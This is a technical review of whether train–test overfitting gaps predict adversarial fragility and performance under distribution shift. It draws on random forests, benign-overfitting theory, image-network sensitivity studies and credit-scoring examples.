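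*Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulated example in which a random forest makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions even though its probability estimates are "catastrophically poor". The paper adds that forests tend to estimate probabilities well in practice, perhaps after the estimates are adjusted to match actual outcome rates.

In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) compared random forests with logistic regression on three medical datasets where the outcome had several categories, such as five types of ovarian tumour. Their measure extends AUC to several categories. It is the probability that, given one patient from each category, the model correctly identifies which patient belongs to a particular category.

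| Dataset | Score by chance | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forests' gaps were between 0.41 and 0.54, while the regressions' were close to zero. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean picking the regression every time. That would be right for brain injury and stroke but wrong for ovarian tumours, where the forest did better on new patients despite a gap of 0.41.

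Barreñada and colleagues also mapped the predictions and found peaks of probability around individual training patients. Where many patients with the same outcome were close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of higher risk, which is a real pattern. Isolated peaks were noise, but the researchers suggest they are often harmless because a new patient is unlikely to fall on exactly the same spot.

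Their simulations show that overfitting, though often harmless, can still reduce test performance. They ran 192 scenarios, varying features such as the number of predictors, the sample size and the minimum size of a tree's final groups. The forests' test AUC was typically 0.025 below the AUC of the true model, and at worst 0.13 below. This loss tended to be larger in scenarios with a higher training AUC, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The median loss was 0.036 where the training AUC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.013 elsewhere. A near-perfect training AUC is therefore a sign that a forest may predict less well on new data, though the loss is much smaller than such a high score would suggest.

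They recommend against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. When they tuned the minimum group size on their medical datasets, the best values were 8 patients for ovarian tumours, 261 for brain injury and 591 for stroke. The brain injury and stroke datasets, where the forest had performed worse than regression, needed far larger groups, which average out more of the noise.

They didn't test small input changes. But their maps show the forest's probabilities changing abruptly where the regression's change smoothly, so a perturbation test might well find that the forest's predictions are more volatile, even on the ovarian data, where it predicted better. Larger groups would probably reduce both the volatility and the gap, but the size of the gap would still be a poor guide to the size of the volatility.

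### Benign overfitting

Forests limit the damage from fitted noise by averaging many trees, and some linear models limit it by spreading the noise thinly over a huge number of inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data almost as well as possible.

Suppose a lender trains a model on 100 borrowers, using one strong input that predicts default and 10,000 weak inputs that don't. The weak inputs are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 0.01. Outcomes have a variance of 0.16 around the true probabilities, as they do when the risk of default is 0.2. Because there are far more inputs than borrowers, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training outcomes exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, and standard training methods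 also tend to reach it.

This solution fits the real pattern with the strong input and the noise with the weak inputs. A borrower's values on 10,000 weak inputs work almost like an identity number, because they have very little in common with anyone else's. The model can use them to raise its prediction for one training borrower to match a chance default, with little effect on its predictions for other people.

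Let $n$ be the number of borrowers, $N$ the number of weak inputs, $\lambda$ the variance of each and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the outcomes. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the fitted noise has approximately these effects:

$$\text{added test MSE} \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{sum of squared weights} \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{N\lambda}$$

In the example, the fitted noise adds $100 \times 0.16/10{,}000 = 0.0016$ to the test MSE, which would be at least 0.16 anyway. The training MSE is zero, so the gap is about 0.16, the same as the lookup table's in the second section. Unlike that table, this model makes useful predictions for new borrowers.

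*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) restates Bartlett and colleagues' conditions, which generalise this picture. The data must have few strong directions of variation compared with the number of records, and very many weak ones. The true relation must be linear and depend mostly on the strong directions.

These conditions are demanding. Shamir (2022) shows in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* that if the true relation isn't linear, the solution that fits the training data exactly generally doesn't approach the best possible linear predictor as the data grow. He argues that we shouldn't generally expect benign overfitting in linear regression. The theory also doesn't cover the logistic regressions in the credit comparisons, because a linear model with 23 inputs normally can't fit data on thousands of borrowers exactly.

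### Why the worst case can be so much worse

The same linear model is very stable under random noise but not under an adversarial change to its inputs. Hao and Zhang measure the size of such a change by its length, $\alpha$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. The most damaging change moves every input slightly in the direction of its weight, which shifts the prediction by $\alpha$ times the length of the weight vector.

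In the example, the squared weights sum to 16, so the weight vector has a length of 4. A random perturbation with a budget of 10% moves each weak input by about 0.001, for a combined length of about 0.1. Most of the effects cancel, so the prediction typically moves by 0.004, less than half a percentage point. An adversary who makes a change of the same length can move it by 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

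More data can make this contrast greater. The second column below has 100 times as many borrowers and 1,000 times as many weak inputs, with the total variance of the weak inputs kept at 1:

| | 100 borrowers, 10,000 weak inputs | 10,000 borrowers, 10 million weak inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test MSE added by fitted noise | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |
| Typical shift from random noise | 0.004 | 0.0013 |
| Largest shift from a change of the same length | 0.4 | 4 |

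A shift of 4 is possible because a linear model's predictions aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. The model gets more accurate and more stable under random noise, but far more vulnerable to an adversary. The ratio between the last two rows is the square root of the number of weak inputs, so with 23 inputs it would be only about 5.

Hao and Zhang prove a general version of this. Write $R$ for a model's mean squared distance from the true predictions on clean data, and $R_\alpha$ for the same quantity after an adversary has made the worst change of length up to $\alpha$ to each record. If $\hat\theta$ is the vector of fitted weights, then

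$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + R \;\le\; R_\alpha \;\le\; 2\left(\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + R\right)$$

Adversarial error $R_\alpha$ depends on the size of the weights as well as on ordinary error $R$. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, $R$ tends to zero as the data grow, but the weights become so large that $R_\alpha$ tends to infinity for any fixed $\alpha$. This happens even though the true relation has modest weights and is robust.

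The result holds only when the noise variance in the outcomes becomes much larger than the total variance of the weak directions divided by the number of records. In the first column of the table, these two figures are 0.16 and 0.01. The vulnerability comes from fitting noise, not from having more inputs than records. Without noise, an exact fit is harmless, because the fitted weights are then the part of the true weights that the training data reveal.

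A natural remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Hao and Zhang show that, under some further conditions, no size of penalty solves the problem completely. A small penalty leaves the adversarial error growing without limit, and a penalty large enough to prevent this makes the ordinary error many times larger than with no penalty. That ordinary error may still be small in absolute terms, though, and a lender worried about fraud might accept it. The conflict between the two errors also disappears if the weak directions quickly become negligible, since the modeller could then drop them. Hao and Zhang extend the vulnerability result to very wide two-layer neural networks, assuming that training barely changes the weights from their random starting values.

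### Any model that fits wrong labels

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a result that doesn't depend on the type of model. The proof assumes that the inputs determine the correct label, but that each training label has been reversed with probability $\eta$. It also assumes that the population falls into small regions, within which all inputs have the same correct label.

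In the simplest case, there are $B$ regions, each with an equal share of the population. If the training set has at least

$$n \ge \frac{B}{\eta}\ln\frac{B}{\delta}$$

records, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every region contains a mislabelled one. A model that fits the training data perfectly gives the wrong answer at each of those records. An adversary who can move people as far as the width of a region can therefore make the model misclassify anybody, by moving them onto the nearest mislabelled record.

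With 100 regions, 2% of labels wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, about 38,000 training records are enough. The model could still be almost perfect on new data. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the exact positions of its mislabelled training records. An adversary could fool it on every new record, but random noise in continuous inputs would have zero probability of hitting one of those positions, so the classifier's perturbation drop would be zero.

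The theorem is harder to apply to a realistic credit table. Even if the second section's 8.4 million cells all held equal shares of the population, the formula would require about 8 billion records. The cells are also so coarse that the adversary would need to make very large changes to cross them. And a borrower's inputs don't determine whether they default.

The idea behind the proof still applies to a fully grown forest. An applicant with a poor record may be close to a training borrower who had an equally poor record but happened to repay, and the forest may predict a low risk in a small region around that borrower. A typing error is unlikely to move the applicant into that region, but someone who can query the model repeatedly might find it. This may partly explain why the random forest in the third section did so badly under attack. It is probably not the whole explanation, since Sanyal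 and colleagues say that models in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

Robustness also depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem for labels that are wrong uniformly at random, but its experiments indicate that natural label errors harm adversarial robustness less. Natural errors may cluster among the hard cases, which would leave larger areas without mislabelled examples.

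Fitting noise doesn't always make a model vulnerable to an adversary, either. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that a linear classifier trained on adversarially altered records can fit noisy labels and still have close to the lowest possible error, on both clean data and data that an adversary has moderately altered. Hao and Zhang point out that this result requires a low level of noise, which makes it consistent with theirs. The result also fits More and colleagues' finding that a model can overfit without steep slopes if its training records are far enough apart, since an adversary can exploit a mislabelled record only if it is close enough to the record being altered.

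## Do neural networks with larger gaps react more to changed inputs?

Among neural networks that classify images, those with larger train–test gaps tend to react more to changed inputs. Researchers found this by training hundreds or thousands of networks in a single study, and it is the best evidence that the gap predicts fragility. The few neural networks in the credit and bicycle studies showed no consistent pattern. Many of the image networks also fitted their training data perfectly, so a larger gap meant more errors on new images. We can therefore learn little from them about a model like XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, which had the largest gap and also predicted best.

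### Measuring steepness around new images

A network that classifies images gives a probability for each possible category. Its Jacobian is a table of slopes $J_{ij}$, each of which is the rate at which the probability of category $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, combined these slopes into one number, the Jacobian norm, and averaged it over test images:

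$$\lVert J(x)\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}(x)^2}$$

The Jacobian norm $\lVert J(x)\rVert$ measures prediction volatility, because adding independent noise with a small standard deviation $\delta$ to every input feature typically changes the predicted probabilities by about $\delta\lVert J(x)\rVert$. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, ArPPV at a small budget $b$ is roughly $b$ times the average norm. Like gradient-based attacks, the norm is not useful for decision trees.

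Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. The networks had 1 to 65,536 units per layer and 2 to 65 layers, and differed in their activation functions, training algorithms and starting weights. The main comparison used only networks that fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10.

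Researchers who studied networks on four image datasets found that, on all four, those with a higher Jacobian norm, meaning their outputs change more when the input changes slightly, tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance. They describe the relationship as strong. The networks' flexibility alone doesn't explain this relationship, because the network with the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 was one of the largest they trained.

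They also tried a more direct measure of jaggedness. Many neural networks have surfaces made up of flat pieces, so they counted how often a network crosses from one piece to another as an image slides sideways. Larger gaps went with steeper slopes, but this count didn't generally correlate with the gap, partly because bigger networks have more pieces anyway.

### Random labels and data augmentation

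Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. They compared true labels with random ones, training with and without data augmentation, different activation functions, and training on small batches of images with training on the whole dataset at once. In each comparison, the setting that gave the larger gap also gave the higher Jacobian norm.

Training a network on random labels is the most direct way to test whether fitting noise makes it fragile. The network has to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images, so with ten categories the gap between its training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. Novak and colleagues found that such networks were more sensitive to changes in their inputs than matching networks trained on true labels.

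The extra steepness probably comes from how people train networks in practice. The minimum slope from the second section doesn't explain it, because that minimum hardly rises with more data when there are many inputs, and these images have 1,728. This experiment is an extreme case, since every label was noise. A credit model that overfits has usually learned mostly real patterns, so the effect on its slopes could be much smaller.

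The result for data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) is harder to interpret. Augmentation reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm, but it may have done so in separate ways. By training on shifted copies, a network learns to give the same answer for slightly different images, which makes it less sensitive. The copies also make the training data more varied, which narrows the gap.

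More recent work suggests that the first effect depends on how close the copies are to the originals. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation method that produced some images near the originals improved overall robustness, while a method that produced no such images did not.

### When the gap is the same as the test error

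If every network has a training accuracy of 100%, the gap is 100% minus the test accuracy. A network that gets 80% of new images right, for example, has a gap of 20 points. Novak and colleagues' main result is therefore equivalent to saying that networks with steeper slopes make more mistakes on new images. It can't show whether the gap helps predict fragility once test accuracy is known, because networks with the same test accuracy also have the same gap.

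Some of the correlation may also come from how networks turn scores into probabilities. With two categories, if $p$ is the predicted probability and $z$ is the score behind it (the log-odds), then

$$\frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dx}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network's predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The same slope in the score therefore makes the probability about 25 times as sensitive at 50% as at 99%. A network that predicts new images well probably makes more confident predictions about them, so it would have a lower Jacobian norm even if its scores were just as steep. Novak and colleagues did find that test performance was less closely related to the slopes of the scores than to the slopes of the probabilities.

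A network can also be confident about images it misclassifies. Some misclassified images had a Jacobian norm many orders of magnitude smaller than that of correctly classified images, so small changes to them barely affected the network's output. Still, most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports a similar relationship between sensitivity and test loss, and extends it to convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Even sensitivity measured before training predicted the test loss. An untrained network can't have fitted any noise, so these differences must come from the network's design and starting weights. Some designs may be both more sensitive and worse at learning from data, so sensitivity and poor test performance could occur together without overfitting causing the sensitivity.

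Novak and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to other tasks. A small change to a photograph hardly ever changes what it shows, so a correct image classifier should not react much to such changes. They say this may not hold for weather forecasting. It probably doesn't hold for credit scoring either, since one more missed payment can be a good reason to raise a borrower's predicted risk.

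### Predicting the gap from perturbations

Other researchers have tried to predict the gap without test data. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited people to devise measures that predict how well a trained network generalises. The two best entries both relied partly on changing the input images. The winners combined a network's accuracy on blends of training images with a measure of how well it separated the categories internally. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) describes the runner-up, which scored networks by how much their output changed after alterations such as cropping the images or changing their colours.

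Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, improved on the idea by testing many sizes of perturbation. They blended each training image $x$ with another image $x'$:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha x'$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to about 0.5 and recorded the network's accuracy $A$ at each step. To summarise the resulting curve, they compared it with that of an ideal network whose accuracy stays at 100%. If $t$ is the size of the perturbation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their Gi-score is

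$$\text{Gi}=2\int_0^1\left(t-\int_0^t A(s)\,ds\right)dt$$

The ideal network scores 0. Suppose two networks both end at 50% accuracy, but one's accuracy falls steadily and the other's drops to that level as soon as the blending starts. The first scores 0.17 and the second 0.50. A test that used only the largest perturbation would rate them equal. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs of this kind, in which the network whose accuracy fell sooner had the larger gap.

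They tested the score on the competition's 550 networks, which fell into eight groups by dataset and design. The competition judged each measure by how much it revealed about the gap beyond what the networks' settings, such as their depth, already revealed. Higher is better:

| Measure | Average over eight groups |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at a single size of blending | 17.5 |
| Gi-score, blending within a category | 21.4 |
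| Winning entry | 21.4 |
| Gi-score combined with accuracy at a single size | 23.6 |

The results behind these averages varied widely. For blending within a category, the Gi-score received a score of 42.4 in one group and 0.8 in another, so the same perturbation test's usefulness depended heavily on the networks and images.

These results are weaker evidence about recording errors than they might seem. Mixing two photographs half and half is a large change, more like averaging two defaulters' files than mistyping an income. Schiff and colleagues also tried adding random noise, the image equivalent of the usual test on tabular data, but it predicted the gap less well than blending did. They also perturbed training images rather than new ones. This may matter because, in Novak and colleagues' study, a network trained on handwritten digits was much more stable close to its training images than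 between them.

In a second experiment, Schiff and colleagues measured how networks respond to rotation, shifts and colour changes. The Gi-score did better here, with results of up to 59. But they applied the same changes to the test images before calculating the gap, so the gap included the accuracy lost to those changes. Unsurprisingly, a network's accuracy on rotated training images helps predict its accuracy on rotated test images.

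### Distance to the decision boundary

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, predicted the gap much more accurately by using margins. A training image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that would flip the network's decision. An exact calculation isn't feasible for a deep network, so they used the approximation

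$$\text{margin}\approx\frac{f_1-f_2}{\lVert\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2\rVert}$$

where $f_1$ is the score of the correct category, $f_2$ is the highest score of any other category, and $\nabla$ denotes the slopes with respect to the inputs. A small lead or a steep slope makes the margin small.

They calculated margins for the images themselves and for the network's internal representation of them at three hidden layers. They then adjusted for scale and summarised the margins at each layer with five figures, such as the median. A regression on the resulting 20 figures accounted for most of the variation in the gap. A simpler measure, based only on the Jacobian at the input, did much worse. (Residual networks are deep networks with shortcuts between layers.)

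| Networks | Number | Adjusted $R^2$, margins at four layers | Adjusted $R^2$, input Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The first measure still predicted the gaps well for networks held out from the regression fitting, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.96. The second had a negative $R^2$, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average gap every time.

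This seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues' result, but their Jacobian measure used the slopes of probabilities at test images, whereas the weaker one here used the slopes of scores at training images. The disagreement suggests that the correlation depends a lot on how people measure sensitivity.

One of their examples contradicts the expected link. They compared a network trained with 20% of its labels corrupted, which reached 55% test accuracy, with one that reached 85%. Both had a training accuracy close to 100%, so their gaps were about 45 and 15 points. The network with the smaller gap had larger margins in its hidden layers but slightly smaller margins at the input. By this measure, slightly smaller changes to the training images would have flipped its decisions. Perturbation tests change the inputs, so margins in the hidden layers can't replace margins at the input.

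### From a large gap back to fragility

All these methods predict a network's gap from its reaction to perturbation. A validator who expects fragility because the gap is large is reasoning in the other direction, which can be much less reliable.

Suppose a bank has 100 models, and 20 of them are fragile. All 20 have large gaps, but so do 40 of the 80 stable models, perhaps because those 40 are random forests. Only 20 of the 60 models with large gaps are then fragile, even though every fragile model has a large gap.

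Inferring sensitivity to changed inputs from a large gap works only if large gaps rarely have other causes, which is more plausible among similar networks than across different types of model. The perturbation that predicted the gap must also resemble the one the bank is worried about. If networks' reactions to blended images predict the gap but their reactions to random noise don't, a large gap is a reason to expect trouble only with blended images.

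Combining many figures makes the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues needed 20 figures to predict the gap so well, and many combinations of those figures give the same prediction. One network could have small margins at the input and large ones in its hidden layers, another could have the reverse, and both could have the same gap.

### Networks built to resist attacks

Developers usually judge a network's resistance to adversarial perturbations by its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly however an adversary alters them within a set limit. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained networks have much higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones. This "robust gap" measures how well resistance to attacks carries over to new images, and it is separate from the ordinary train–test gap on unaltered images.

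Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, deliberately produced large robust gaps. Their networks were designed so that the scores can't move farther than the input does. If the highest score exceeds the next by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, no input change of length $\varepsilon$ can change the predicted class. For their usual $\varepsilon$ of 36/255, the difference has to be above 0.2.

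They trained two of these networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, without augmentation. One of them resisted nearly all attacks on its training images, even when the changes were seven times the usual size. Both did much worse on test images at every size of change. So a network can have a large gap even though its slopes are limited everywhere, which fits the theorem by More and colleagues in the second section that a model can overfit without being steep. Small changes to an image can't make such a network's scores jump, but they can still change its decisions on new images, where the scores may be close together.

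Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a network with a smaller gap can rely on more fragile information. They used principal component analysis to split the CIFAR-10 images into strong patterns, which account for most of the variation between images, and faint ones. An ordinary network given only the 16 strongest patterns had a training accuracy of at least 99% but a test accuracy of about 43%, a gap of at least 56 points. A network given everything except the 512 strongest patterns reached about 85% on test images, so its gap was at most 15 points. The faint patterns it relied on accounted for only 2% of the variation, and a small, well-chosen change can erase them.

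Prach and Lampert prove a theorem about the extreme case. They construct problems in which one tiny input always gives the right answer and all the other inputs are large but very hard to learn from. A model that uses the tiny input is right on all training and test data, so it has no gap. But an adversary can erase that input, and without it any learning method would be right less than 51% of the time on average.

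### The gap as a sign of room for improvement

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, then retrained them with millions of extra generated images. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its decision provably can't change when the image is altered within a set limit. The larger a network's gap on clean data had been without the extra images, the more certified accuracy it tended to gain from them. Because this correlation is with the gain in certified accuracy, it isn't evidence that a large gap makes networks fragile.

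The size of the gap correlates with the improvement, which doesn't show that networks with larger gaps were less robust to begin with. A large gap indicates that a network has fit a limited set of images closely, and such a network can improve more when it is given extra images.

The extra images nearly closed the gap for every kind of network, so comparing results with and without them can show whether the networks also became less fragile. For each network, the table shows the best result with extra images after the same amount of training as without them. "Drop" is the most accuracy that an attack within the budget could remove, calculated as clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

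| Network | Clean, original data | Certified | Drop | Clean, extra data | Certified | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet with dropout | 53.4% | 39.7% | 13.7 | 53.3% | 41.3% | 12.0 |
| SortNet without dropout | 56.1% | 37.4% | 18.7 | 54.4% | 41.7% | 12.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | 57.2% | 34.0% | 23.2 | 62.0% | 37.5% | 24.5 |
| LOT, large | 76.6% | 64.4% | 12.2 | 81.4% | 69.1% | 12.4 |
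| GloroNet, large | 79.3% | 65.2% | 14.1 | 80.3% | 68.1% | 12.2 |

Certified accuracy rose in every row, but the drop fell in only three of the five. LOT gained almost five points of certified accuracy because it classified more clean images correctly, and its drop hardly changed. A developer who looked only at certified accuracy would conclude that closing the gap had made LOT more robust, although an attack could still remove just as much accuracy as before. (LOT and GloroNet faced a different kind of attack from the others, so their drops aren't comparable with those in the first three rows.)

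The two SortNet rows contain the best evidence here that a larger gap goes with poorer robustness. Without extra data, removing dropout raised the gap on clean data from 4.16 to 12.89 percentage points. Clean test accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but certified accuracy fell by 2.3. Since the network with the larger gap was more accurate on clean images, generally poor predictions can't explain its fragility. The same pattern appeared when Altstidl and colleagues trained both versions for twice as long.

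With extra data, the version without dropout had a certified accuracy 0.4 points higher, or 1.1 points higher after the longer training. The researchers take this as a sign that a large gap at the start can lead to better robustness later. But they also say that minor changes, including a different random seed, can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the advantage may be partly or wholly due to chance.

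They found little robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. The last version of each network was always within half a point of the best one. They used certified training, though, so this doesn't contradict the finding for adversarial training.

### Why the studies disagree

The image studies cover a far wider range of gaps than a bank would normally see. Jiang and colleagues' convolutional networks had gaps of 1 to 35 percentage points, and their CIFAR-100 networks 1 to 75. Jiang's team created this range deliberately by corrupting the labels for some networks and applying such heavy penalties to others that even training accuracy fell. The three models in the Taiwanese study had AUC gaps of 0.008 to 0.035.

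A strong correlation can weaken when the models being compared have similar gaps. Suppose the gap and the Jacobian norm have a correlation of 0.8 across a varied set of networks, and a developer keeps only models whose gaps are a quarter as spread out. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation among those models is about 0.32. The gap could therefore be good for distinguishing a network that has memorised random labels from a normal one, but poor for ranking three carefully tuned credit models.

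The correlation can also depend on how researchers vary the networks. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, warn that if a study varies only a few settings, those settings may affect both sensitivity and generalisation and so produce a correlation by themselves. Data augmentation, for example, can affect both. The competition's scoring reduces this problem by taking the networks' settings into account, which may be one reason the same measure did well in some groups and badly in others.

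The studies also use different perturbations. Novak and colleagues measured the average effect of tiny random changes, Schiff and colleagues used large blends, and Altstidl and colleagues considered the worst possible change up to a set size. The linear model in the previous section showed that fitted noise can have almost no effect under tiny random changes and a huge effect under the worst possible change. In tabular data, a perturbation can also change a category, and the order of the Taiwanese models was different again under those changes.

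Test accuracy is probably the most important difference between these results. In sets of networks with perfect training accuracy, those with larger gaps always predict worse on new data, whereas in the Taiwanese data and all three bicycle pairs, the model with the larger gap predicted better. The image results are a good reason to distrust a network that has a large gap and makes many errors on new data, but its test accuracy would already be a reason to distrust it. A model with a large gap and good test accuracy is harder to judge, and only the SortNet comparison resembles that case. It favours the expected link between a larger gap and poorer robustness, but it involves a single design, image data and worst-case changes.

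## Does the gap predict performance on later or different populations?

Once you know how well a model does on ordinary test data, the train–test gap probably doesn't help much in predicting its performance on later or different populations. For image classifiers, test accuracy alone predicts accuracy on many new populations so closely that the gap could hardly improve the prediction. On other populations the prediction from test accuracy fails, sometimes because the models have memorised noise, so a large gap can be a reason to trust the test score less. The evidence from lending is much more limited.

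### Why a new population is a different test

Under distribution shift, unlike in a perturbation test, every record may be accurate, but the people have changed or their circumstances have.

Suppose half of a lender's past applicants were employees, who default 10% of the time, and half were self-employed, who default 30% of the time. A model has learned both rates correctly. If the self-employed share rises to 80%, the inputs have shifted and the overall default rate goes from 20% to 26%, but the model still predicts the right rate for each group. If a recession instead raises the default rate of the self-employed to 50%, the relation between inputs and outcome has shifted. The overall default rate rises to 30%, and the model now understates the risk of half its applicants by 20 percentage points.

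The outcome rate changed in both cases, so a lender can't tell from a rise in defaults alone whether the model has gone wrong. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) say in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, the outcome rate and the relation between inputs and outcomes.

The train–test gap doesn't show how the recession will affect the model. If the lender splits its old records at random, both halves come from before the recession, and the model does equally well on both. The gap also doesn't show whether the model relies on other patterns that hold only in the original population. Perhaps one broker used to screen its customers carefully, so the model learned that they rarely default. This holds in both the training and test data until the broker stops screening, after which it no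 longer holds for new customers. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. Learning it isn't overfitting in the sense of fitting noise, and it doesn't widen the gap.

### Test accuracy as a predictor

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They measured each model's accuracy on new images from the population it was trained on and on images from a shifted population, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

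The points fell close to a straight line after they rescaled both axes with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$. This converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{test accuracy})$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, a model with 84% test accuracy would get 76% on the shifted population, and one with 97.7% would get 92%. Both lose accuracy, but the second model is still more accurate.

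| Original population | Shifted population | Models | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Same categories, different source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial fog added | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
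| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The pretrained models were pretrained on ImageNet. The satellite result is closest to a lender's problem because the new images come from later years.

### What is left for the gap to explain

To find out whether the gap adds anything, a researcher could put it into the same equation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{test accuracy}) + c\,(\text{train–test gap})$$

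If $c$ is close to zero, two models with the same test accuracy should do equally well on the new population, even if their gaps differ. Miller and colleagues didn't fit this equation, but where test accuracy explains 99.7% of the variation, the gap can explain at most another 0.3%.

They also varied several things that normally change the gap: the share of the CIFAR-10 training images used (from 1% to 80%), the number of passes through the data, the model size and the strength of regularisation. A network trained on 1% of the images will usually have a much larger gap than one trained on 80%, but all the models stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The models included random forests, which typically have large gaps. For these shifts, the gap seems to matter only through test accuracy.

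Larger gaps could still be associated with worse performance on new populations if the gap merely mirrors test accuracy, as it did for many image networks in the previous section. Ng and colleagues usually stopped training when a network reached about 99% training accuracy, so their data can't separate the gap from test accuracy either.

They tested a different predictor, calculated from the shifted data itself. For each new image or sentence, they made 10 altered copies and calculated the share that the network put in the most common category. Over 3,222 networks and more than 100 pairs of training and test populations, networks with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate on the new population. This measure doesn't require the correct answers, so a lender could calculate something similar for new applicants before any of them could default. *On the Strong Correlation Between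 Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) similarly argues that methods for predicting the train–test gap are of limited use under shift because they ignore what the new data look like, and it measures a model's consistency on the new data instead.

### Where test accuracy stops working

The linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on new data did not hold for tissue samples. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test data had between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accuracy on samples from the new hospital.

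The relationship also broke down for random noise, the image equivalent of a perturbation test. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise matched the correlations in the images. As with the near-duplicate bills in the third section, independent noise can expose large weights that ordinary test data and correlated noise largely hide. Test accuracy is therefore a worse guide to the effect of recording errors than to that of many changes in population, so the gap has more potential to help with recording errors. In Miller and colleagues' theoretical version of this problem, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is an effective defence.

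More worryingly, better test accuracy could go with worse accuracy on the new population. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in the same tissue data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took 10 networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained each one's last layer 100 times, using 10 further seeds and stopping after 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at the original hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they trained sets of 24 last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. They also found inverse relations, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

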